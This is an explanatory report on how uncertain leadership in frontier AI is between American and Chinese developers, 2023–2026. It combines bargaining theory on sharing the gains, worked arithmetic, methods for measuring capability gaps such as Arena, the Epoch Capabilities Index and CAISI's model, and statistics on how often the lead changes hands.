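# How uncertain AI leadership is among states and laboratories, 2023–2026

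## What it means for the AI leader to be unknown, and why early agreement depends on it

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people can. The first to succeed could earn enormous profits. Some people believe that the country that gets there first could also dominate the world, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Several researchers have proposed that the rivals promise one another a share of the gains before anyone wins. The promise suits both sides while neither knows who will win, but once one of them has won, it would only lose by keeping the promise. How long such a bargain remains possible therefore depends on how uncertain AI leadership still is.

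An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by running it on vast amounts of text, images and other data, and adjusting these numbers until the output improves. Training the model and running it for customers both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips that companies install in data centres. Rendall and colleagues note that more data and compute have steadily improved performance for at least a decade. This is why most estimates of who is ahead include compute.

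A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Models do not stay at the frontier for long. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Some developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware, including rivals, can download and run these open-weight models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks supply much of the public evidence about who leads, but they are flawed. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong.

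Few companies build frontier models. The main American laboratories are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and xAI compete with them. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which have released many of their models with open weights.

### The veil of uncertainty

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made the case for agreeing early in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), a book about how people with opposed interests could all accept the same constitution. They argued that people who would fight over a particular decision can often agree on the rules for making decisions, because a general and long-lasting rule will apply to many cases that nobody can foresee. In their example, a dairy farmer opposes a cut in milk subsidies because he knows what it would cost him. He might still support a rule that bars government from interfering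 in any price, because he cannot tell whether it would make him richer or poorer.

Someone who does not know what position they will end up in guards against the worst outcomes and tends to prefer rules that look fair from any position. Brennan and Buchanan illustrate this with a lottery in which one citizen, drawn at random, becomes dictator and decides who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of being drawn, but almost everyone would reject the scheme because the possible loss far outweighs the possible gain.

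In 1989 the political scientist Oran Young drew on their book in *The politics of international regime formation*, which models how states bargain over new institutions. He wanted to explain why states set up joint arrangements for some cross-border problems but fail to do so for others that look similar. Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) defines the veil of uncertainty as arising from whatever makes it hard for people to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time.

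The veil of uncertainty differs from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which is a thought experiment. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes Rawls's veil as a device that keeps the parties from knowing their own moral beliefs or the position they will occupy in society. The veil of uncertainty is a claim about what real people know at a particular time, so it can be tested against evidence, and it can be true one year and false a few years later. Unlike Rawls's parties, American and Chinese officials know which country they serve, but they may not know which country will lead in AI.

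MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the argument to those two countries in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Each country could bind itself to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that both countries would sign because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. The countries would need to agree before superintelligence exists, because afterward the winner would have no reason to share.

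Constitutional rules last for decades, and a person who loses by one this year may gain by it later. A race to superintelligence, by contrast, may happen only once. If so, the uncertainty is about a single outcome, and each new model or data centre provides some information about it. That uncertainty tends to shrink as the race goes on, though a reversal of fortunes can increase it again.

Not everyone accepts that veils of uncertainty explain real constitutions. The blog post *Magna Carta Club* argues that most constitutional rules lock in existing advantages, citing the US Constitution as evidence. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a reassessment of Brennan and Buchanan's book, grants that uncertainty widens the scope for agreement but leaves open whether it does so enough to win everyone's consent. That doubt matters less for AI, where a bargain might need only a handful of signatures.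 The objection about locked-in advantage matters more, because a state that thinks it is ahead will try to write its lead into the terms. Simple arithmetic indicates how far it can go before the other side rejects the deal.

### A worked example

Two rivals compete for a prize of 100. The winner takes all of it and the loser gets nothing. Each values an amount x at the square root of x, so the whole prize is worth 10 units of satisfaction and a quarter of it is worth 5. The favourite wins with probability p, and both rivals agree on p. (The numbers are illustrative. The formula, the table and the variations on them are own arithmetic, not a published result.)

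Without a deal, the favourite has a chance p of getting 10 units and otherwise gets none, which averages 10p. A sure amount of 100p² gives the same satisfaction, since its square root is 10p. The favourite therefore accepts any sure share above 100p². The underdog wins with probability 1 − p, and by the same reasoning accepts any sure share above 100(1 − p)². Subtract both minimum shares from the prize:

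100 − 100p² − 100(1 − p)² = 200p(1 − p)

The remainder is the insurance gain, the amount the rivals can divide between them simply by replacing a gamble with a certainty.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the underdog accepts | Insurance gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 16 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 1 | 18 |
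| 0.99 | 98.01 | 0.01 | about 2 |

The window for a deal closes gradually, shrinking only from 50 to 42 when an even race moves to odds of 70 to 30. Most of the loss comes later, as one rival becomes a strong favourite, and a little of the window remains until the result is certain. A clear favourite therefore does not by itself end the case for a deal.

The favourite stops accepting an even split much sooner, once 100p² exceeds 50, at a p of about 0.71. At 0.9 the underdog can get at most 19, and at 0.99 at most 2. An underdog that waits for proof that it is behind can still get a deal, but only on poor terms.

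MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures match the row for 0.8, where the underdog would settle for as little as 4 and the favourite for 64, so both gain from an 80–20 split. In their account, the two countries lose their incentive to agree when superintelligence arrives. By the arithmetic, most of that incentive can disappear well before then, as soon as the result looks predictable. They make a similar point about power within a country. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, those people will do more to keep what they expect to get.

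### What the example assumes

The result depends on the risk aversion built into the square root. If each rival were instead risk-neutral, so that twice the prize was twice as good, the favourite would want 100p and the underdog would want 100(1 − p). These claims add up to the whole prize at any odds, so the insurance gain is zero. A government that liked risk would be harder still to satisfy. If it valued x at x², because only near-total control seemed worth having, it would want about 71 in an even race, and two such governments would want 141 out of 100.

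Rivals who care only about rank have nothing to insure either. To governments that only want to finish ahead, a 60–40 split is complete victory for one side and complete defeat for the other, so the side offered 40 would rather take its chances. If a tie counts as half a win, an even split is worth no more than an even race, so the favourite rejects it once p passes 0.5. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which fits this picture, but a slogan is weak evidence of what a government would accept in private talks.

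The parties must also be able to divide the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, assume this in their model of competing firms, and suggest that the prize could be profits, market share or economic power. Profits are easy to split, but military superiority is not, because sharing a decisive advantage eliminates it. The bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe partly avoids this problem, since a winner can respect a rival's sovereignty without handing over weapons.

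The assumption that rivals agree on the odds is easy to overlook, and it may be the first to fail. If each rival puts its own chance at 0.7, each wants 49, and the gain from a deal falls from 50 to 2. If each puts its chance at 0.75, each wants 56 and no deal is possible, even though an outside observer would call the race even. Rendall and colleagues argue that because AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, rival states are likely to judge the balance of power differently. They might even go to war, each believing that it stands a good chance. Uncertainty helps a bargain only when the rivals themselves are uncertain. Better public measurement could therefore help by lowering two inflated estimates, or do harm by revealing that one side is far ahead.

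The hardest assumption to accept is that the terms can be enforced. After the race, the winner owes a payment and receives nothing in return. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winning firm may even gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. In an even race with an equal split, a party that intends to keep its word gains from signing only if it thinks its rival is more than about 41% likely to do the same (own arithmetic).

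Young (2012), in *Sugaring off*, a summary of his research on environmental governance, argues that international agreements can work without enforcement. Some give their members no reason to cheat, some survive a good deal of cheating, and some gain domestic political supporters. Little of this applies to a single enormous payment by a winner who may no longer need anyone's goodwill. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a related case, a treaty that caps the computing power used in training, and assumes that reputation would be the great powers' main reason to comply. Reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI keep trading profitably with states that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain.

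The veil can itself weaken the terms. Young argues that a thicker veil makes the parties more open to considerations of fairness, but also more likely to attach conditions, expiry dates and easy exits. An exit clause may be harmless in a fishing quota, but it would defeat an agreement to share the gains of AI, because the winner would be the party most likely to use it.

### The gain from a safer race

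A sharing agreement can also make the race less dangerous, even if the winner is known in advance. Bova and colleagues show this with a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

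When all firms know one another's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin in capability over the next firm (Δ) and on enmity (e), which measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety once Δ reaches e, so a leader with a competitor close behind reduces safety to stay ahead.

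With an enmity of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and a winner known to everyone, the winner's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Suppose every firm then signs a windfall clause, a pledge that the winner will give a fixed fraction of the prize to good causes. Winning becomes less of an advantage, so competitors press less hard and the leader can be more cautious. If the firms regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, a pledge of about 87% of the prize raises safety to 1. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.65 (own arithmetic from the formulas of Bova and colleagues). The leader gains even though it was sure to win and is assumed to have no aversion to risk.

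Bova and colleagues found that, over much of the range they examined, firms have more reason to join a windfall clause after they learn their positions than before. At high levels of enmity, they often have more reason to join before. Firms that learn their positions midway also prefer an early pledge to none, though the leader would like to weaken it. This is reassuring about the period before the race ends, but it does not settle whether a firm will pay once it has won and the danger has passed.

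The safety gain requires a close race. When Δ is at least as large as e, the leader already chooses full safety, and a pledge can only cost it money. A race can be close even when nobody expects the lead to change hands. In that case, there is a large safety gain but no insurance gain. If the lead is wide but a rival might still overturn it, there is some insurance gain and little or no safety gain.

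Other models of the race reach similar conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), when the winner takes almost the whole prize, firms are under pressure to deploy early for fear of coming second. If the rivals share the prize equally, that pressure disappears, and each firm can wait until deployment is worth the risk of failure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, and finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less of an advantage. In that model, uncertainty also makes a pause possible under more conditions, but the uncertainty is about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, and both states already know which of them is ahead.

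### Four questions about who leads

In the worked example, p is the chance of being ahead on the day the parties divide the gains. People who argue about who leads in AI often mean something else by "leads".

People who name an AI leader may mean whoever has the best released model. Outsiders can roughly check this by running the models that laboratories sell or publish on the same benchmarks. Most public rankings measure only this.

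A laboratory has a working model before it sells one, and may hold it back for testing or its own use. Outsiders see little of an unreleased model, so the laboratory knows more than they do about its chances of leading. If the model is strong, the laboratory rates those chances higher than its rivals do and wants a larger share than they see reason to give. If it refuses an even split, they may take the refusal as a sign of hidden strength. Bova and colleagues left this case out of their analysis because a pledge would also signal a firm's hidden capabilities.

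Compute is easier to observe, since chips and data centres are physical objects. Ho and colleagues suggest that advanced AI's reliance on large computing resources may make major projects easier to track. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already act on this reliance by restricting sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But compute is only one input to AI progress, and Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a fixed cap on training compute because data and algorithms improve too. The owner of the largest data centre therefore may not have the best model.

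The formula depends only on who will lead when the gains are there to divide, which nobody can observe in advance. Released models, secret models and compute are all evidence about who that will be, but they can point in different directions. The odds also depend on which rivals are compared. Two American laboratories might have nearly even odds against each other while the United States was a nine-to-one favourite over China. The insurance gain would then be close to 50 for the laboratories and 18 for the two states.

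## How to measure the gap between two AI developers

Even when "leader" means only the developer with the best released model, estimates of its lead differ widely. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about two months behind the best American models. The US government's testers estimated the gap at about eight months, and a simple calculation from a third set of scores gives nearly eleven.

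### Arena: votes between pairs of answers

Visitors to the website Arena type a request and receive two answers from models whose names they cannot see. They vote for the answer they prefer. From these votes Arena calculates a rating for each model, much as chess federations calculate Elo ratings from games. If one model's rating is d points above another's, and ties are left aside, its expected share of the votes is

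1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A difference of zero gives 50%, 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points gives 91%.

The best-known claim based on these ratings comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464, so Stanford HAI reported an American lead of 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

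The percentage means very little, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, and the American lead would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,400 points instead, the lead would be 61%. On all three scales, voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time (own arithmetic). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported the figure as a lead of "less than three percentage points", which wrongly implies a difference between scores on the same test.

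A 56% share of the votes is a narrow win, but it only measures what voters like. When two models both handle an everyday request well, voters may choose based on tone or layout. Stanford HAI used ratings that Arena had adjusted for style, which removes part of this effect but doesn't help voters who can't check a difficult proof. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped Arena's ranking for web-page code in July 2026 but solved only about 39% of a set of very hard mathematics problems on which some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

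Arena's users keep sending new requests, so a developer cannot simply memorise the answers, but it can still adapt to the site. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who found that extra training data from Arena improves results on Arena-style tests. They also warned that developers may test or swap versions of a model outside the public record.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

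Once the best models score near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and older models score near zero on a much harder replacement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models across old and new benchmarks.

The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, uses models that have taken several tests to link those tests together. Suppose that models A and B took an easy test, while B and C took a hard one. B's two results indicate how much harder the second test is, and this puts A and C on a common scale. In symbols, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

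σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

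The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, like Elo's, so gaps are meaningful in points but not as percentages. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index can cover many years, and it does not need results for every model on every test, although each model needs at least four.

Epoch AI warns that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. Some of the underlying results come from developers, who may report only the favourable ones, so Epoch AI also uses results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models.

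### CAISI's one-parameter model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American and Chinese models for the government. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

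p = σ(θ − δ)

When θ equals δ, the model succeeds half the time. The odds of solving a task, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ−δ), so a given increase in θ multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports θ on an Elo-like scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. Arena's scale is based on the odds of winning a vote and has a different zero, so a CAISI score of 800 cannot be compared with an Arena rating of 1,424.

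V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task are about one-fourteenth of GPT-5.5's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 99% of the time, the two models' success rates should be nearly equal (own arithmetic).

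On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro scored 46%, so GPT-5.5 solved about 1.7 times as many tasks, not 14 times as many. Benchmarks mix tasks of middling difficulty with some that both models solve easily and some that neither can solve, which narrows the difference between their total scores.

CAISI's formula is simpler than Epoch AI's because it has no slope, so it treats every task as equally good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, even if the task is badly written or its answer has leaked. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts well. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard tools were built for exam results. In AI data, the test-takers' abilities may fall into clusters, and there are far more questions and fewer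 test-takers. CAISI's fit for V4 Pro, for example, used 35 models.

The method works best when one evaluator runs all the tests under the same conditions, as CAISI does. Running so many tests takes time and money, so CAISI covers far fewer models than Epoch AI.

### From scores to months

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points because it can be compared with the time left before the rivals would have to divide the gains. The lag is usually defined as the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old.

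Epoch AI gives V4 Pro 149.24 points on the ECI. The first American model to score at least that high was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, which makes the lag 8.5 months. The lag can also be calculated from the gap in points. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released the day before V4 Pro, scored 161.71, or 12.5 points higher. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap corresponds to 10.7 months.

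| Yardstick | Comparison for V4 Pro | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| CAISI's suite | Level with GPT-5 | about 8 |
| ECI, gap to standard GPT-5.5 | 9.4 points at 14 a year | 8.1 |
| ECI, first American model at that level | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
| ECI, frontier trend line | Passed 149.2 in mid-July 2025 | 9.2 |
| ECI, gap to GPT-5.5 Pro | 12.5 points at 14 a year | 10.7 |

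(The four ECI lags are own arithmetic from Epoch AI's scores.)

The table excludes Arena because Stanford HAI's Arena ratings predate DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek's best model in March 2026 had 1,424 points, so voters would have preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to it about 61% of the time (own calculation). That percentage doesn't measure how many months DeepSeek was behind.

The ECI rows differ although they use the same scores. GPT-5.5 Pro was above the trend line at release, which lengthens any lag measured from its score. Dating the first model to reach a given level has a different weakness, because scores rise in jumps. DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro scored 155.18, just above GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.07, so the first American model to match it was GPT-5.3 Codex, released 6.3 months earlier. Had the update scored 0.11 points less, GPT-5.2 Pro would have matched it and the lag would have been 8.1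 months (own arithmetic). For this reason, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare trend lines, but concedes that they can hide a real change of pace.

The measured gap also depends on the date of the estimate. The day before V4 Pro came out, DeepSeek's best model was V3.2, with 146.47 points, a score OpenAI's o3 had passed a year earlier. The release cut DeepSeek's lag from about 12 months to 8.5 (own arithmetic). A follower's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model, so an estimate made on release day shows the lag at its smallest.

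Another way to measure a lag is to estimate when the follower will reach the leader's present level. scaling01 treats this as a forecast, which is more uncertain than measuring a past lag. For a past level that the follower has since reached, the lag is the number of months it took. No DeepSeek model had a central score above GPT-5's 150 until 31 July 2026, almost 12 months after GPT-5's release, though V4 Pro had come within a point of it in April.

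Published averages need the same care. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal nearly seven months, not four.

### How the measurements go wrong

The choice of benchmarks can determine how large the measured gap is. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on three of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's results: ARC-AGI-2, a set of hacking challenges called CTF-Archive-Diamond, and PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language. On the other six, it was never more than 7 points behind, and it tied on one of them, a mathematics test. A developer that left out the three benchmarks with large gaps could honestly report a near tie, and DeepSeek's report included none of them.

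A model's training data may also include the test questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. The usual sign is a good result on a public test and a poor one on a similar private test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, and 44% on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. This drop is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on the answers, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41% on the same tests. PortBench may just be harder for models at this level.

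Confidence intervals show how far a score might move if the evaluator had drawn a different sample of tests or questions. Epoch AI's 90% interval for V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2. With the American scores held fixed, the bottom of that range gives a lag of 10.5 months and the top gives about 5 (own arithmetic). CAISI's margins of 28 points on each score still leave GPT-5.5 far ahead, with odds between roughly 11 and 18 times better if the two errors are independent. V4 Pro's score of 800 is too close to GPT-5.4 mini's 749, which has a margin of 46, to tell which model is better. Intervals also widen with less data. In the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider interval than the other models' scores.

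ECI scores can also change after publication, because Epoch AI fits them all together and each new result can shift every model's score. Epoch AI once listed GPT-5.2 Pro at between 152 and 153, and later at 155.07. That revision equals about two months of progress at the frontier, so comparing an old score for one model with a new score for another can create or erase an apparent lag of that size.

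Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model is allowed to do. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and many do better when they can use more tokens for reasoning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, explains that the ECI uses each model's best score on a benchmark across all settings. One model's best may come from a far more expensive setting than another's. CAISI instead gives every model the same token limit, for example one million weighted tokens on PortBench. This is fairer in one sense, but it can penalise a cheap model that reasons at length, and it may hide what any model could do with more tokens. Prompts also affect scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer. For comparison, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were at most 3 percentage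 points apart on the same tests.

### The case against CAISI, and its answer

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI. When NIST (2025) announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, it listed security failings alongside the finding that DeepSeek's models advance "Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives". An agency with these concerns has some reason to conclude that Chinese models are worse. Press coverage can also make CAISI's findings sound stronger. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's chart of V4 Pro as showing that the gap keeps widening, but CAISI's text describes an American lead of roughly eight months and does not mention a change.

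In response to the charge that it cherry-picked tests, CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance rather than choosing tests by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to rule out errors in how it ran the model. Both are good safeguards, and the advance commitment rules out the simplest form of cherry-picking, which is to run many tests and keep only those on which Chinese models do worse.

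An evaluator can favour one side by deciding beforehand which skills count. CAISI gave its five domains equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test in its published results, counted for more than any single mathematics test. The cyber result is weaker than it looks, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the total with its statistical model. PortBench's questions are secret, so outsiders cannot rerun it without access.

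CAISI's benchmark suite also changes between evaluations. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, its only software benchmark was SWE-Bench Verified. By July 2026 CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning from its overall score and added a new cyber test. Evaluators need hard new benchmarks as old ones become too easy, but committing to a suite for one evaluation does not make its results comparable with those of the next.

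The best check is whether other evaluators find a similar gap. Epoch AI's scores put V4 Pro 8.5 months behind by the usual definition, and it estimates the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. Epoch AI and CAISI share some benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, so they may share some errors. The UK institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evidence for an American lead of several months therefore does not rest on CAISI alone. CAISI's specific figure of eight months is less certain, and DeepSeek's figure of two looks like the outlier.

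### A checklist for claims about a gap

- Which two models does the claim compare, and on what date? A follower looks best on the day it releases a model.
- Who chose the benchmarks, and did they choose before seeing the results?
- Does the gap hold on questions that the developers could not have seen?
- What is the unit? Ignore percentages of Elo or ECI scores, and convert a difference in ratings into a share of votes or the odds of solving a task.
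- If the claim is in months, do they come from a release date, a trend line, or a gap in points divided by a rate of progress?
- How many months wide is the confidence interval, and do all the scores come from the same edition of the index?
- Did each model have the same token budget, tools and quality of prompt?
- Has an evaluator with a different national or commercial interest found a similar gap?

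## How often the lead passes from one laboratory to another

A laboratory deciding whether to sign a sharing agreement needs to know how likely today's leader is to be ahead when the gains arrive. Past changes of lead give a first estimate, and the ECI is the most useful record of them because it puts every leading model since GPT-4 on one scale. Here, the leader is the company whose released model has the highest ECI score.

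Scores up to June 2026 in the table below come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave the last two as whole numbers. Each model's days run from its release to the release of the next model with a higher score. (The days, like the other counts, shares and margins below, are own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

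| Released | Model | Company | ECI | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 84 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 104 |
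| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 | 16 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 28 |
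| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 84 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 164 | 2 |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 166 | |

The calculations below stop at 3 September, but the record has moved again since then. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes these as the two models at the top of the ECI. GPT-6 Astra therefore ranks below Fable 5.2, so Anthropic led from 9 November at least until OpenAI's next release.

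### Models change more often than companies

Epoch AI used an earlier edition of the same index to measure how long each model led. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 different models led, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The table gives the same median, 49 days, for the 17 models from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5.

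OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 changes. From April to November 2025, o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, all from OpenAI, held the record in turn. The short stays at the top therefore only partly support the interpretation in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that competition had become much fiercer.

The lead had passed from one company to another nine times by June 2026, and it passed a tenth time when OpenAI released Astra in September. These changes have not become more frequent. There were four in 2024, four in 2025, and two in 2026 by early September, with at least one more by 9 November.

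A company therefore stays in the lead much longer than a model does, at least in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's five completed spells in the lead lasted 352, 72, 200, 216 and 180 days. Anthropic's three lasted 40, 84 and 86 days, and Google's two lasted 16 and 23 days. Each time a rival took the record, OpenAI regained it within three months.

Adding up the spells gives each company's share of the 1,269 days from 14 March 2023 to 3 September 2026:

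| Company | Days in front | Share of all days | Share since GPT-4 lost the record | Share of the last 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,020 | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 210 | 17% | 23% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 3% | 4% | 6% |

OpenAI's share of the whole period is high partly because it had almost a year without a serious rival. The later columns are a better guide to the present, though even there OpenAI led on about 70% of days. Google's share depends on the release date used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's earlier edition says o1 led for 98 days instead of 104, which implies a release date of 25 March 2025. Using that date raises Google's share of the whole period from 3.1% to 3.5%.

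### Would the leader still lead a year later?

The insurance gain depends less on the shares than on persistence, which is how often the company that leads today also leads at a later date. Persistence can be measured by comparing the leader on each day in the record with the leader 365 days later. This gives 904 pairs of days, the last starting on 2 September 2025.

| Company in front | Days | Also in front a year later |
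|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 764 | 537 (70%) |
| Anthropic | 124 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 16 | 0 |
| All | 904 | 537 (59%) |

On 59% of days, the leading company was also in the lead a year later, though it had often lost and regained the lead in between. If the favourite's true chance of leading a year later were 59%, and all its rivals counted as a single opponent, the formula in the worked example would give an insurance gain of about 48, close to the maximum of 50.

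The 59% figure is only a rough base rate because it hides a large difference between companies. All 537 of the matching days belong to OpenAI. Someone who ignored the current leader and always named OpenAI would have been right about the following year on 74% of days, so knowing who was ahead added nothing to knowing which company was usually ahead. Using 74% instead of 59%, the insurance gain would be about 38.

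The 904 days also provide far fewer than 904 independent observations, because days within one spell nearly all give the same result and the whole record contains only ten completed spells. The company in front was also in front six months later on 65% of days, a year later on 59%, and two years later on 83%. A leader is unlikely to be safer over two years than over one. With so few spells, the two-year figure is high because a few long ones happen to fall two years apart, including Anthropic's in the summers of 2024 and 2026.

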